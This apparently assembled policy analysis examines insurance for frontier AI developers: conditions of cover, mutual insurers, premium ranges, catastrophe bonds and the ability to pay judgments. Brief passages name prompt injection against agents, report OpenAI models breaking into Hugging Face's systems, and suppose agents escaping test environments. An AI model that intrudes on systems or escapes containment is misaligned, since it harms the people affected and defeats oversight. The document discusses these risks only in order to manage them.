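Many cyber insurers won't sell a policy to a company unless its employees log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code sent to a phone. Trout offers this as a model for AI. An insurer that can't calculate how much a precaution reduces a developer's risk could still refuse to cover any developer that doesn't take it. It could also inspect the developer during the year and pay for safety research. None of this requires a large premium or a discount for careful developers.

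Trout has a commercial connection to the idea. After finishing the research, Trout joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI agents along with a standard for the agents to meet. The company didn't fund the research.

If an insurer offers a discount for a precaution, a developer that doesn't take the precaution loses only the discount. If the precaution is a condition of cover, the developer loses the whole policy. It will therefore meet the condition when

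**value of having cover > premium + cost of meeting the condition**

The value of cover includes the claims the insurer would pay and any business the developer would lose without a policy. The hypothetical developer pays a $15 million premium and has $10 million a year in expected claims. Suppose some customers insist on proof of insurance, and losing them would cost the developer $200 million a year in profit. Cover is then worth $210 million a year, so after paying the premium, the developer would spend up to $195 million a year to meet the insurer's conditions. That is 26 times the $7.5 million discount for halving its risk, but too little to justify the month's delay, which costs $305 million.

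If no customer cared about insurance, cover would be worth only $10 million, which is less than the premium. The developer might still buy a policy to protect itself from a sudden large loss, but it would have little reason to change its practices to keep the policy.

### Which conditions an insurer could set

Trout wants insurers to issue policies only to developers that meet a safety and security standard. The standard might include protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an AI agent reads. The insurer only has to decide that the protection is worth having and check that the developer uses it. This partly answers Schwarcz and Wolff's complaint that insurers can't tell how much safer one developer is than another.

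Multi-factor authentication is an unusually good candidate for a condition of cover. It is cheap, an outsider can check it, and criminals steal so many passwords that insurers can learn from claims whether it works. Keeping a highly capable model under control is much harder to turn into a requirement. A developer could run every test on an insurer's list and still miss the dangerous behaviour. A condition also gives the developer no reason to do more than it requires.

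Even in cyber insurance, the record is mixed. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) summarises research by Schwarcz and Wolff, which found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, and set shallow requirements that they enforced inconsistently. Trout describes more recent practice, in which insurers continuously scan customers' systems and agree on a few basic requirements. Both accounts could be right, because insurers can demand more when cover is scarce than when they are competing for customers. They may therefore drop requirements imposed after a year of heavy losses once losses fall.

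Another problem with inspection is access. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to vetted users. According to CSIS, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that limited releases leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". An insurer could make access a condition of cover, but it might hesitate to do much with that access because courts can hold insurers liable for the safety services they provide. Trout notes that this liability discourages some insurers from offering such services.

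### Why Trout prefers a single insurer

Competition also discourages insurers from paying for research. If one insurer funds work that makes every developer safer, its rivals can offer those developers lower premiums without having shared the cost. Trout compares this to fireproofing a house, which also protects the neighbours. The homeowner has no financial reason to consider the neighbours' benefit, but an insurer that covers the whole street does.

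For example, suppose research on monitoring AI agents costs $40 million a year and cuts expected claims against each of five developers by $12 million. No developer would pay for it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered two of them, because it would save only $24 million. An insurer that covered all five would save $60 million, so it would fund the work. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that insurers with a monopoly invest more in preventing losses.

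Trout would prefer this insurer to be a mutual, owned by the developers it insures. It would return any surplus to them. It could also borrow their engineers, so it should understand the technology better than an outside insurer. Trout expects it to fund research on controlling untrustworthy AI agents and testing for dangerous capabilities, but not research on entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its members' existing products.

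Developers probably wouldn't set up such a mutual unprompted. Trout proposes that the government require the few most advanced developers to hold perhaps $2 billion or more of cover against named catastrophes, and bar them from using captives (insurers that a developer owns to cover itself). If they failed to form a mutual, the government would make the insurance industry jointly cover them at a higher price.

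Members of a mutual insurer have a reason to watch each other, because they pay for each other's accidents. If five members split losses equally, each pays $400 million of a $2 billion claim. A 2% yearly chance of such a claim against one member therefore costs each of the others $8 million a year on average. Persuading that member to halve its risk would save each of them $4 million a year. That would pay for some inspectors, but it is a small sum to a company deciding whether to confront a rival.

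Weil's suggestion that developers share the losses from a catastrophe would put more of their money at risk. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes a version in which the other developers pay only the damages that the responsible one can't, and riskier developers pay more. Suppose a developer has a 0.2% yearly chance of leaving $100 billion in damages unpaid, and four others would split that amount equally. Each of them then faces an expected cost of 0.2% × $25 billion = $50 million a year from that one rival. Friedman expects developers to respond by agreeing on safety practices and perhaps by forming a mutual insurer, as many of the largest American law firms have done even though they compete for clients.

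The history of the American nuclear industry suggests that the premium may matter more than an argument based purely on conditions allows. In 1975 Congress made reactor operators share the cost of a major accident at any plant. According to Trout, they didn't create a mutual or police each other effectively until after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, when they also started paying premiums in advance. The possibility of a large future bill was apparently not enough to make them act sooner.

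Under a negligence rule, a mutual could even hold safety back, because courts often compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. If the mutual developed a better technique, members slow to adopt it might lose lawsuits they would previously have won. Trout accepts that a monopoly insurer would have reason to bring careless members up to the industry standard but less reason to raise the standard itself. This is one reason Trout favours strict liability.

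### Whether developers need the cover

In 2012 American and European sanctions cut off most tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so the tankers couldn't unload and Iran's exports fell sharply, as CSIS recounts.

American law doesn't require frontier developers to insure against harm from their models. Trout notes that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough cover, but both have kept releasing more capable models.

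Business customers put some pressure on AI vendors to carry insurance. Trout calls general liability and cyber policies "practically a prerequisite" for selling AI to large companies. Armilla AI, which sells AI cover and so has an interest in reporting demand for it, says some customers now ask for that too. Its *AI Insurance* (2026) describes buyers of AI products, including agents, who want the vendor to guarantee performance, compensate them for harmful outputs and show proof of insurance. Its *Covering AI* adds that contracts name risks such as discrimination and copyright infringement, and often require eight-figure limits per claim. The law firm Honigman warns that a vendor may have no insurance to pay the compensation it promises, and that the customer's own policies probably won't fill the gap.

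But the vendors in *Covering AI* are mid-sized companies, which a customer can replace fairly easily. Frontier developers have more bargaining power. OpenAI's standard terms cap its liability to a business customer at the previous 12 months' fees, except for intellectual property claims. CSIS reports that large companies accept terms from frontier developers that they would refuse from other suppliers, because they have few alternatives. A customer that can't get OpenAI to accept more liability is unlikely to get it to change its safety practices for the sake of an insurance policy.

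Customers also ask for insurance to protect themselves, but a serious accident might hurt someone who isn't a customer. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July 2026, so it had no chance to ask for proof of insurance beforehand.

Insurers that cover AI developers' business customers could put indirect pressure on the developers. If they refused to cover businesses that used a model without a recognised safety certificate, the model's developer would lose sales even if it never bought insurance itself. The insurer Beazley already asks its customers structured questions about how they manage AI before it covers them, according to CSIS. Many other insurers, however, have sought permission to exclude all AI claims, and a blanket exclusion gives a safer model no advantage over a riskier one.

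Lenders can also make insurance necessary. Trout writes that after the terrorist attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover and major construction projects stalled, because bank loans often required that cover. There is little sign yet of lenders asking AI developers for comparable cover. A bank that finances a data centre will normally want insurance against fire, but a fire policy gives the insurer no say over the models run inside the building.

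Securities law requires a newly listed company to tell investors about its risks, but not to insure against them. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to begin the process of selling shares to the public, warns about uninsured catastrophes. People who buy the shares despite this warning have accepted the gap in the company's insurance.

Listed companies usually insure their directors against shareholder lawsuits, and those insurers could ask about safety. But Trout cites research by the legal scholars Tom Baker and Sean Griffith, who found that such insurers often fail to take steps that would limit corporate misconduct.

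### Whether an insurer would refuse

If the law required cover, an insurer's refusal could shut a developer down. But an ordinary insurer would usually rather raise its price than refuse. If the hypothetical developer's risk doubled to 4%, for example, the insurer could double the premium to $30 million and keep the client. An insurer with only five clients might lose a fifth of its income by turning one away. The insurer would have a stronger reason to refuse if a single claim could bankrupt it, or if the developer wouldn't let it inspect anything.

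Members of a mutual might judge each other leniently in the hope of being treated the same way, or vote against a rival's model for commercial reasons. Trout points out that no single member would control the board. That helps if one member is reckless, but not if all of them want to release new models quickly.

Competition law makes it even harder for a mutual to refuse a developer. Trout acknowledges that American insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law but not when they organise a boycott, so a mutual couldn't arbitrarily exclude a developer. An excluded developer would almost certainly argue in court that the decision was arbitrary. Friedman suggests an explicit antitrust exemption for safety agreements between developers, which might help a mutual defend itself.

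The safety body that nuclear operators set up after Three Mile Island once forced out a plant owner's chief executive. According to Trout, it did so by leaking damaging information to the government regulator, which could revoke the company's licence. Frontier AI developers hold no comparable licence that a regulator could revoke.

Milder penalties are more credible. Friedman imagines a mutual that offers basic cover to developers that meet minimum standards, and more cover to those that go further. A mutual could also exclude one model until its developer fixed a fault. If the law required cover for every model, the exclusion would delay that model's release without closing the company.

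### What a condition adds to an audit

In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the agreement keeps the United States on a path of self-regulation. The administration's AI task force has since set a deadline for hiring the auditors, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadline as 31 December and reports that the companies also have January dates for control standards and board reviews.

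An insurer that only asked whether a developer had an auditor would therefore add nothing, but it could attach a consequence to what the auditor found. If an audit showed that a developer's AI agents could escape from their test environment, a "morally binding" promise might not make the developer change course. An insurer could give the developer 60 days to fix the problem and end its cover if it didn't.

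Desai (2026), who heads a company that sells AI assessments, asks "Who audits the AI auditors?" in the opinion piece *Schellman CEO*. An insurer could also be selective about auditors, and it has a reason to reject lenient ones because it may have to pay for whatever they miss.

Audits could help insurers in turn. CSIS wants governments to license independent verifiers and speed up work on the standards they would apply, because insurers can't see how companies manage their AI. With a reliable audit, an insurer would need fewer in-house specialists. But it might then accept the auditor's certificate without examining the audit itself, much as cyber insurers have often accepted their customers' questionnaires.

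## How large a frontier developer's premium could be

The hypothetical developer's $15 million annual premium and $500 million policy limit are both assumptions. Insurers rarely publish what they charge a particular client, and news reports about frontier developers' policies give the coverage limit but not the premium. Applying the premium rates for similar risks to those reported limits gives a rough range for the premium.

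### What insurers charge per dollar of cover

A typical cyber policy costs between 0.05% and 0.5% of its limit each year, according to Trout, and technology errors-and-omissions cover costs between 0.3% and 3%. At the cyber rates, $300 million of cover would cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Cover for very large and complicated cyber risks occasionally costs about ten times the usual rate.

Cover for AI catastrophes would be much more expensive. After talking to insurers, Trout estimates that a few of them might sell a few hundred million dollars of it for a premium of roughly 6% to 10% of the limit. Hardly anyone sells such a policy yet, so this is an informed guess about what insurers would charge.

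The rate for a real developer could be lower or higher than these ranges. Trout expects that if a law required only about $100 million of cover, some insurers would undercharge to win customers and collect data on claims. But a frontier developer attracts far more lawsuits than an ordinary software company. CSIS cites figures from Testudo, which sells AI insurance, showing that the cumulative number of American lawsuits over generative AI grew almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025. Given those figures, an insurer would probably want more than 3% for a developer's errors-and-omissions cover.

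### How much cover developers can buy

In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Bipasha Dey of Reuters noted that another of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, but all the sources agreed that the cover fell far short of OpenAI's potential losses. Almost a year later, CSIS still estimated that the most cover a frontier developer could buy was in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

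Anthropic seems to be in a similar position. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance didn't fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with a group of authors. That settlement was five times OpenAI's reported limit. In the filing, Anthropic warns that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, according to *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026).

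Companies that need a high limit usually buy it in layers, which together form a tower. One insurer might pay the first $50 million of a loss and another the next $50 million. The specialist AI insurers sell only small layers. CSIS reports that Armilla offers up to $25 million per client and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company up to $50 million. At those limits, a $300 million tower would need 6 to 12 insurers. A $2 billion tower, the minimum that Trout would make frontier developers carry, would need 40 to 80.

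Insurers offer much more coverage in older industries. Trout finds that the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, have limits in the low billions. Some companies hold several such policies, but Trout doubts that any has more than $20 billion of coverage in total. The figure in the cash test comes from this estimate.

The table multiplies these limits by the premium rates. It also shows how much less a careful developer would pay than a careless one, assuming a 30% discount.

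| Limit | Premium rate | Yearly premium | Differential at an assumed 30% | Would insurers supply it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million, ordinary technology errors | 0.3% to 3% | $0.9 million to $9 million | $0.27 million to $2.7 million | Probably, but this is near the most that any developer is reported to have |
| $300 million, AI catastrophes | 6% to 10% | $18 million to $30 million | $5.4 million to $9 million | Perhaps, from a few large insurers |
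| $500 million, AI catastrophes | 6% to 10% | $30 million to $50 million | $9 million to $15 million | Doubtful; Trout expects supply to fail much beyond this |
| $2 billion, AI catastrophes | 6% to 10% | $120 million to $200 million | $36 million to $60 million | No |
| $20 billion, AI catastrophes | 10% | $2 billion | $600 million | No |

In today's market, a frontier developer's premium would therefore be between $1 million and $50 million. The hypothetical developer's $15 million premium is reasonable within that range, although its $500 million coverage limit is higher than what OpenAI reportedly has.

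The limit affects the premium much more than the rate does. Raising the rate from 3% to 10% makes the premium a little over three times as large, while raising the limit from $300 million to $20 billion makes it about 67 times as large. Anyone who wants premiums big enough to worry a frontier developer mainly has to find insurers willing to offer higher limits.

The larger sums in the table are probably a little too high, because the table applies one rate to the whole limit. The upper layers of a tower usually cost less per dollar of coverage than the lower ones, since fewer losses reach them. A developer's total insurance bill could still exceed its premium for AI harm. According to Sellers, Anthropic's filing mentions the rising cost of insuring its directors and officers against lawsuits, and that premium may have little to do with how safe its models are.

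### Why one flaw can be so expensive to insure

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses that use AI, each with a $10 million limit, and every business has a 1% yearly chance of a claim that uses up its limit. The insurer expects 10 claims a year, costing $100 million. If the claims are unrelated, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 1 in 500, so $200 million would cover the claims in almost any year.

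Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model, and the only thing that can go wrong is a flaw in that model. The insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other year. The expected loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer needs 50 times as much money in reserve.

Investors want a return on that money. If they want 6 percentage points a year more than it would earn in safe assets, and the insurer has no other costs, the premiums are

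**unrelated claims: $100 million + (6% × $200 million) = $112 million, or about 1% of the combined limits**

**one shared flaw: $100 million + (6% × $10 billion) = $700 million, or 7% of the combined limits**

The second rate is close to the one Trout's insurers had in mind for AI catastrophes. The match is partly luck, because the example's numbers are invented, but the example shows how a rate can reach 7% when the chance of a loss is only 1%.

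An insurer with a single AI developer as a client could offer it some cover by balancing that policy against unrelated risks such as hurricanes. But the insurer probably also covers many businesses that use the developer's models, so one flaw could lead to claims on the developer's policy and on thousands of others. According to CSIS, Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker that OpenAI used, told the Financial Times that insurers can't afford a mistake "that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses".

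Insurers have coped with shared software failures before. Trout puts their losses at about $3 billion from NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017, and at $400 million to $1.5 billion from the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a faulty security update crashed computers at many companies. Neither event led to a large rise in cyber premiums. But cyber insurers had limited their exposure through low caps on payouts and exclusions for catastrophes, so this record doesn't show that they could have sold much more cover at the same price.

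CSIS argues that AI risk is worse than cyber risk, because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software, while a flaw in an AI model could affect everyone using it. This contrast seems overstated, since CSIS itself uses the CrowdStrike outage as an example of a shared failure. Its argument that insurers know little about the size of a typical AI claim is more convincing. Its examples range from 812 Canadian dollars, for false information from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.

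American property and casualty insurers have enough capital to write larger policies. They hold about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, so a $20 billion policy for each of five frontier developers would put about 9% of it at risk. But the same capital already backs their policies for other clients. Trout estimates the combined limits of those policies at $30 trillion to $45 trillion, assuming that the industry's $0.9 trillion of yearly premiums averages 2% to 3% of the limits. Insurers can offer this much coverage only because they don't expect to pay every policy's limit at once. To take on a few very large AI policies, they would have to give up a lot of ordinary business, and they would charge enough to make up for it.

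### How exclusions affect the premium

Insurers are also excluding AI risks from policies that companies already have. Policies that don't mention AI may still cover it, which the industry calls "silent AI." The law firm Fenwick says this cover is rapidly ending, and warns that a claim could now fall into a gap between two policies or face different exclusions in different layers of a company's coverage.

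The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. According to Honigman, they remove general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, which also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. W.R. Berkley proposed excluding any claim involving the "actual or alleged use" of AI, which would let it refuse a claim merely because someone said AI was involved. In July 2026 the Insurance Services Office confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents too.

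These filings overstate how much cover has disappeared, since an insurer can get permission for an exclusion and never use it. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed. But cover was already patchy. A chart reproduced by CSIS and based on Aon's work compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance. It marks 13 of the 112 combinations as available, 9 as limited and 90 as excluded. Many of those gaps would exist without AI, because employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to pay for a patent dispute. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions in more detail. It also finds that insurers explicitly cover some losses, might cover others by default, and are starting to exclude others.

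Silent cover rewards a safer model little more than an exclusion does, because an insurer that never charged for AI risk has no AI charge to discount. CSIS cites a July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which found that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in unpriced silent cover. The company sells cover that prices AI risk, so it has a commercial interest in that finding.

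Exclusions might therefore help in the long run if they lead companies to buy separate AI policies priced to reflect the risk. Cyber insurance developed this way. Insurers excluded computer-related losses from general policies and sold separate cover for them, a process that CSIS says took about 20 years.

Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* describes total premiums in the separate market for AI coverage as "immaterial". It also explains that when the usual errors-and-omissions insurers add AI to a policy, they base the price on the client's revenue, number of employees, industry and past claims, without evaluating how the client's models behave. If a frontier developer's insurers do the same, the differential in the first row of the table is close to zero.

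### Whether a 30% discount is realistic

Insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims, according to Trout. If a precaution halves the expected claims and the rest of the premium stays the same, the premium falls by 20% to 30%. The discount in the table is therefore at the top of the range a developer could expect for halving an ordinary risk, unless the insurer also cut the rest of the premium.

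For catastrophes, the discount could be much smaller. In the example of 1,000 businesses that share one model, halving the chance of a flaw would cut the expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. The insurer would still need to hold $10 billion in reserve in case the flaw appeared, so the premium would fall from $700 million to $650 million, a discount of 7%. If the claims were unrelated, the premium would fall by about half, because the insurer would also need a smaller reserve.

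The policies with the highest premium rates may thus offer the smallest discounts for safety. On the $2 billion policy, a 7% discount is worth $8.4 million to $14 million, compared with $36 million to $60 million at 30%. A developer might save more by opening its records to the insurer, as Weil's charge on opacity encourages, but the premium would still include the cost of capital even if the insurer knew the risk exactly.

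### What a law could do about the limit

Trout's proposed requirement of $2 billion in cover is more than the market will supply (see the table). The premium would then depend heavily on whether developers formed a mutual or bought cover that the government had forced commercial insurers to provide.

Suppose claims average 2% of the limit, or $40 million a year per developer. A commercial insurer charging 6% to 10% would collect $120 million to $200 million. A mutual might collect as much at first, but it would return the surplus, so over many years its members would pay little more than the $40 million plus running costs and the cost of providing its capital. A mutual, the kind of insurer Trout prefers, would therefore be one of the cheapest for developers. This doesn't have to weaken the incentive to reduce risk, because halving the risk would save $20 million a year in expected claims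 under either arrangement, and the extra that a commercial insurer charges is for things unrelated to the developer's own safety.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop, in which the government would pay for catastrophic losses beyond what private insurers could cover. The United States already has similar schemes for nuclear accidents and terrorism. A backstop could raise the limit far above $2 billion, but the developer's premium would rise with it only if the government charged for its share. Trout has suggested elsewhere that the government should charge a price based on risk, and acknowledges that this would in effect be a tax.

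### A catastrophe bond for AI

Money from outside the insurance industry could also raise the limit. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil propose that developers use catastrophe bonds, which insurers already sell to investors to cover hurricanes and earthquakes.

Investors would buy a bond from a separate company, which would hold their money as collateral in safe assets. Each year, the developer would pay them a coupon, the equivalent of a premium. If a defined AI disaster happened, some or all of the collateral would go towards the damage, and the investors would lose that amount. Otherwise they would get their money back when the bond ended. Since the money is set aside in advance, the developer wouldn't have to worry about its insurer going bankrupt in the same disaster.

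Reti and Weil calculate the coupon by adding the expected loss to the expected loss times a "risk multiple", which rewards investors for taking the risk. They assume an expected loss of 2% of the collateral a year. Past catastrophe bonds have had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks, so they assume 4 to 6 for AI:

**2% + (4 × 2%) = 10%**

**2% + (6 × 2%) = 14%**

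One estimate of the market's size assumes that five developers would each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million in total. That would cover a 14% coupon on about $350 million of collateral, or a 10% coupon on $500 million.

The $10 million premium is a guess at what developers would tolerate, and is little guide to how large a premium the risk would justify. Reti and Weil call it "not implausible" because frontier developers already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance. It also doesn't buy much cover. Divided among five developers, the collateral is $70 million to $100 million each, well below the limit OpenAI reportedly already has. Reti and Weil see this as a starting point and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

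Investors in the bond would need to know exactly what counts as a disaster. The bond could pay out when a court awards damages, but that could take years. It could instead pay out after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access on its own to resources above some threshold. This would be faster, but it is hard to choose an event that reliably signals a catastrophe. The bond could also pay out once AI losses across the whole industry passed a certain total, which would avoid arguments about who was responsible but spread the cost of one developer's carelessness over the others. Reti and Weil think an early bond might combine the first two, setting the money aside after a measurable failure and releasing it once a court confirmed liability.

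### How much the safety index could move the coupon

Reti and Weil want to reward safer developers by linking the coupon to a "Catastrophic Risk Index", an independent score of each developer's safety practices. A developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge that depended on its score. The index doesn't exist yet, but Reti and Weil think an industry group or standards body could build it from the work of organisations that already test AI models for dangerous behaviour, such as METR and Apollo Research. Developers would have to publish information about their risks and submit to outside audits.

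They don't say how large the surcharge should be, but the size of the bond limits it. A developer with a $10 million coupon could save at most $10 million, even with a perfect score. Suppose the safest developer pays 10% and the riskiest pays 14%. With $100 million of collateral each, the difference is 4% × $100 million = $4 million a year, which would just cover the hypothetical developer's outside testing. If a better score lowered only the expected loss, from 2% to 1%, and investors still wanted the same extra return, the saving would be $1 million a year.

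In a $5 billion market, each of the five developers would have $1 billion of collateral, and the same four-point difference would be worth $40 million a year, which could pay for a lot of testing and monitoring. But to match the $305 million cost of the hypothetical developer's one-month delay, each developer would need about $7.6 billion of collateral. That is $38 billion for all five, over seven times the largest market Reti and Weil predict.

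Investors might also ask for more than 14%. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, so hurricane bonds appeal to investors who want to spread their risks. A serious AI disaster, however, would probably make AI companies' shares fall at the same time as bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but investors would probably want the developer to cover the cost through a higher coupon, however good its safety score.

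If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the index or couldn't tell when they would lose their money. Either way, developers would need to find other cover or bear the losses themselves.

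## Whether developers would buy cover or carry the losses themselves

Frontier developers don't have to buy liability insurance, and a rich company often has little reason to. Because of loading, the hypothetical developer pays $15 million a year for cover against claims that average $10 million a year, so over the long run insurance costs it $5 million a year more than paying the claims itself.

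Homeowners pay more in premiums than they expect to lose because a fire could ruin them. Most shareholders in a large company also own shares in many others, so they can live with one having a bad year. They would want the company's managers to be risk-neutral, which means caring about the average cost and not how much it varies from year to year. A risk-neutral company would rather pay $500 million once in 50 years than $15 million every year, which adds up to $750 million over the same period.

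Trout assumes that companies are usually risk-neutral, so it is puzzling that large ones buy so much insurance. One of Trout's explanations is that they are paying for services, since an insurer may be better than its client at settling claims and preventing new ones. Cover can also save a company from raising money in a hurry. Suppose raising $500 million just after an accident would cost the hypothetical developer an extra $100 million. If the chance of an accident is 2% a year, avoiding that cost adds $2 million a year to the policy's value, which is still less than the $5 million of loading.

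### The ceiling on a voluntary premium

A developer that is free to refuse cover will pay only up to a certain price:

**highest voluntary premium = the developer's own estimate of the claims the insurer would pay + other benefits of cover**

The developer may underestimate the risk. Suppose the true yearly chance of the $1 billion loss is 2%, but the developer believes it is 0.5%. It then expects the insurer to pay out an average of $2.5 million a year (0.5% × $500 million). Avoiding a hurried fundraising is worth another $0.5 million at those odds, so the developer would pay at most $3 million. The insurer wants $15 million, so the developer doesn't buy the cover.

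This matters when the developer considers spending $4 million on outside testing that would halve its risk. Without insurance, it believes the testing would save it 0.25% × $1 billion = $2.5 million and bring $1 million of other benefits, for a total of $3.5 million, so it doesn't test. With an accurately priced policy, testing would save it $7.5 million on the premium. It would also expect to save 0.25% × $500 million = $1.25 million in uninsured losses, and the other benefits would bring the total to $9.75 million. The developer would therefore test if it were insured, but it never buys the policy because it underestimates its risk.

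A sensible developer quoted six times its own estimate might conclude that it had missed something. It might also conclude that the insurer knows less about AI, and it would often be right. Trout expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry full of venture-backed start-ups, and also mentions the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for a prize tends to be someone who has overestimated its value. Similarly, the developer that moves fastest could be the one that has most underestimated the danger.

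Voluntary cover can also attract mainly the riskiest developers, a problem economists call adverse selection. The three developers in the earlier example have yearly risks of 1%, 2% and 6%. An insurer that can't tell them apart quotes each of them $22.5 million. If they know their own risks and get no other benefit from the policy, it is worth $5 million to the first, $10 million to the second and $30 million to the third, so only the riskiest buys. Once the insurer realises this, it raises the price to $45 million, and that developer drops out too. Opening their records to the insurer wouldn't persuade them to buy, because even an accurate premium includes loading. The safest developer, for example, would be charged $7.5 million for cover worth $5 million to it.

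Customers who insist on proof of insurance can greatly raise the most a developer will pay for cover, but they may accept the developer's own promise to pay for losses instead, especially if the developer is rich.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have done

OpenAI has considered two ways of paying for its own losses, according to the Financial Times report that Dey summarised in October 2025. One was self-insurance, which meant setting aside money from its investors. The other was to set up its own insurance company, or captive, which would collect premiums from OpenAI and keep the money separate to pay claims.

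Anthropic has had to use its own funds towards its $1.5 billion copyright settlement of 2025. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), it paid a $450 million instalment in August 2026. Exclusions may explain part of the gap in its insurance cover. Abrams (2025), writing about the case, notes that directors' and officers' policies often exclude intellectual property disputes.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. It had raised $32 billion from investors by October 2025, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so the settlement was just under 5% of that. OpenAI had raised $60 billion, 200 times the highest reported figure for its AI cover.

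Developers may still want insurance but be unable to buy it. Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers lack "enough capacity" for companies that build AI models. The settlement is also a poor guide to how developers would prepare for accidents. The case was about how Anthropic had obtained books, which no safety test of its models would have changed.

Zeballos-Roig reports Anthropic's warning that its insurance policies might not match the "scale of harm" from AI incidents. That warning concerns the supply of insurance and doesn't show how much cover Anthropic would buy if it could. According to Sellers, the company's share filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. By giving them, Anthropic is acting as an insurer itself. A business partner who trusts Anthropic to keep that promise has less reason to ask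 for proof of insurance.

### Which developers could pay $20 billion

Trout asked which AI companies would go bankrupt from a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the upper limit of commercial cover. If a developer could pay that much itself, insurance would do little to fix the judgment-proof problem.

On Trout's figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily, since each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral, Cohere and Imbue probably failed. Their valuations ranged from about $1 billion to $6 billion, and most of that value lay in software and know-how, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and in staff, who can leave.

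Trout grouped Anthropic with the start-ups that a $20 billion loss would probably bankrupt, although its investors might have rescued it. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and had yearly revenue of around $2 billion. Trout was unsure about OpenAI, which was worth $300 billion but was losing billions of dollars a year. After a disaster, its investors might have put in more money or rushed to sell. xAI looked safer because it had the backing of Elon Musk, the world's richest person, and a supercomputer it could perhaps sell.

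Anthropic now has far more money. It has raised $141 billion and has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A $20 billion judgment would take about 15% of the cash it has on hand. Mowshowitz also reports that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half of 2026, at $3.9 billion. EconoTimes notes that Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but Mowshowitz explains that the loss came from revaluing notes (a form of debt) as Anthropic's share price rose.

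OpenAI could probably absorb a large loss more easily now, too. The State of AI put its valuation at $852 billion in mid-2026, so a $20 billion judgment would be about 2% of the company's value, down from nearly 7% in Trout's test. Investors would have a strong reason to rescue a company worth that much, although its valuation isn't cash it could use to pay the judgment.

Whether xAI would buy cover or carry the losses itself depends on its corporate structure. It is now part of SpaceX, which is much larger, but a parent company doesn't normally have to pay its subsidiary's damages. Musk, as a shareholder, wouldn't have to pay them either. SpaceX and Musk would probably pay anyway if the AI business were still worth saving, but after a disaster it might not be.

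| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion in mid-2025? (Trout) | Could it pay in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Probably not without new investment | Yes, from cash |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Probably, by raising money |
| xAI | More likely than the other start-ups | Probably, if SpaceX chose to help |
| Mistral, Cohere, Imbue | Probably not | Probably not |

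The result changes most clearly for Anthropic, but its cash may make it look financially safer than it is. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic will need much more revenue or new investment to meet them, and a serious accident could cut off both just as the damages fell due. A $20 billion judgment wouldn't bankrupt the company on its own, but it might if sales collapsed at the same time.

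Trout had previously argued that being judgment-proof was the industry's main problem, and was surprised to find that it probably wasn't. The new figures strengthen that finding for losses of up to $20 billion, but they are much weaker evidence about larger losses. In mid-2025, $20 billion was a third of Anthropic's value. *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports a $965 billion valuation from the company's latest private funding round, a third of which is about $320 billion. Some of the catastrophes that worry Trout and Weil would cost more than that.

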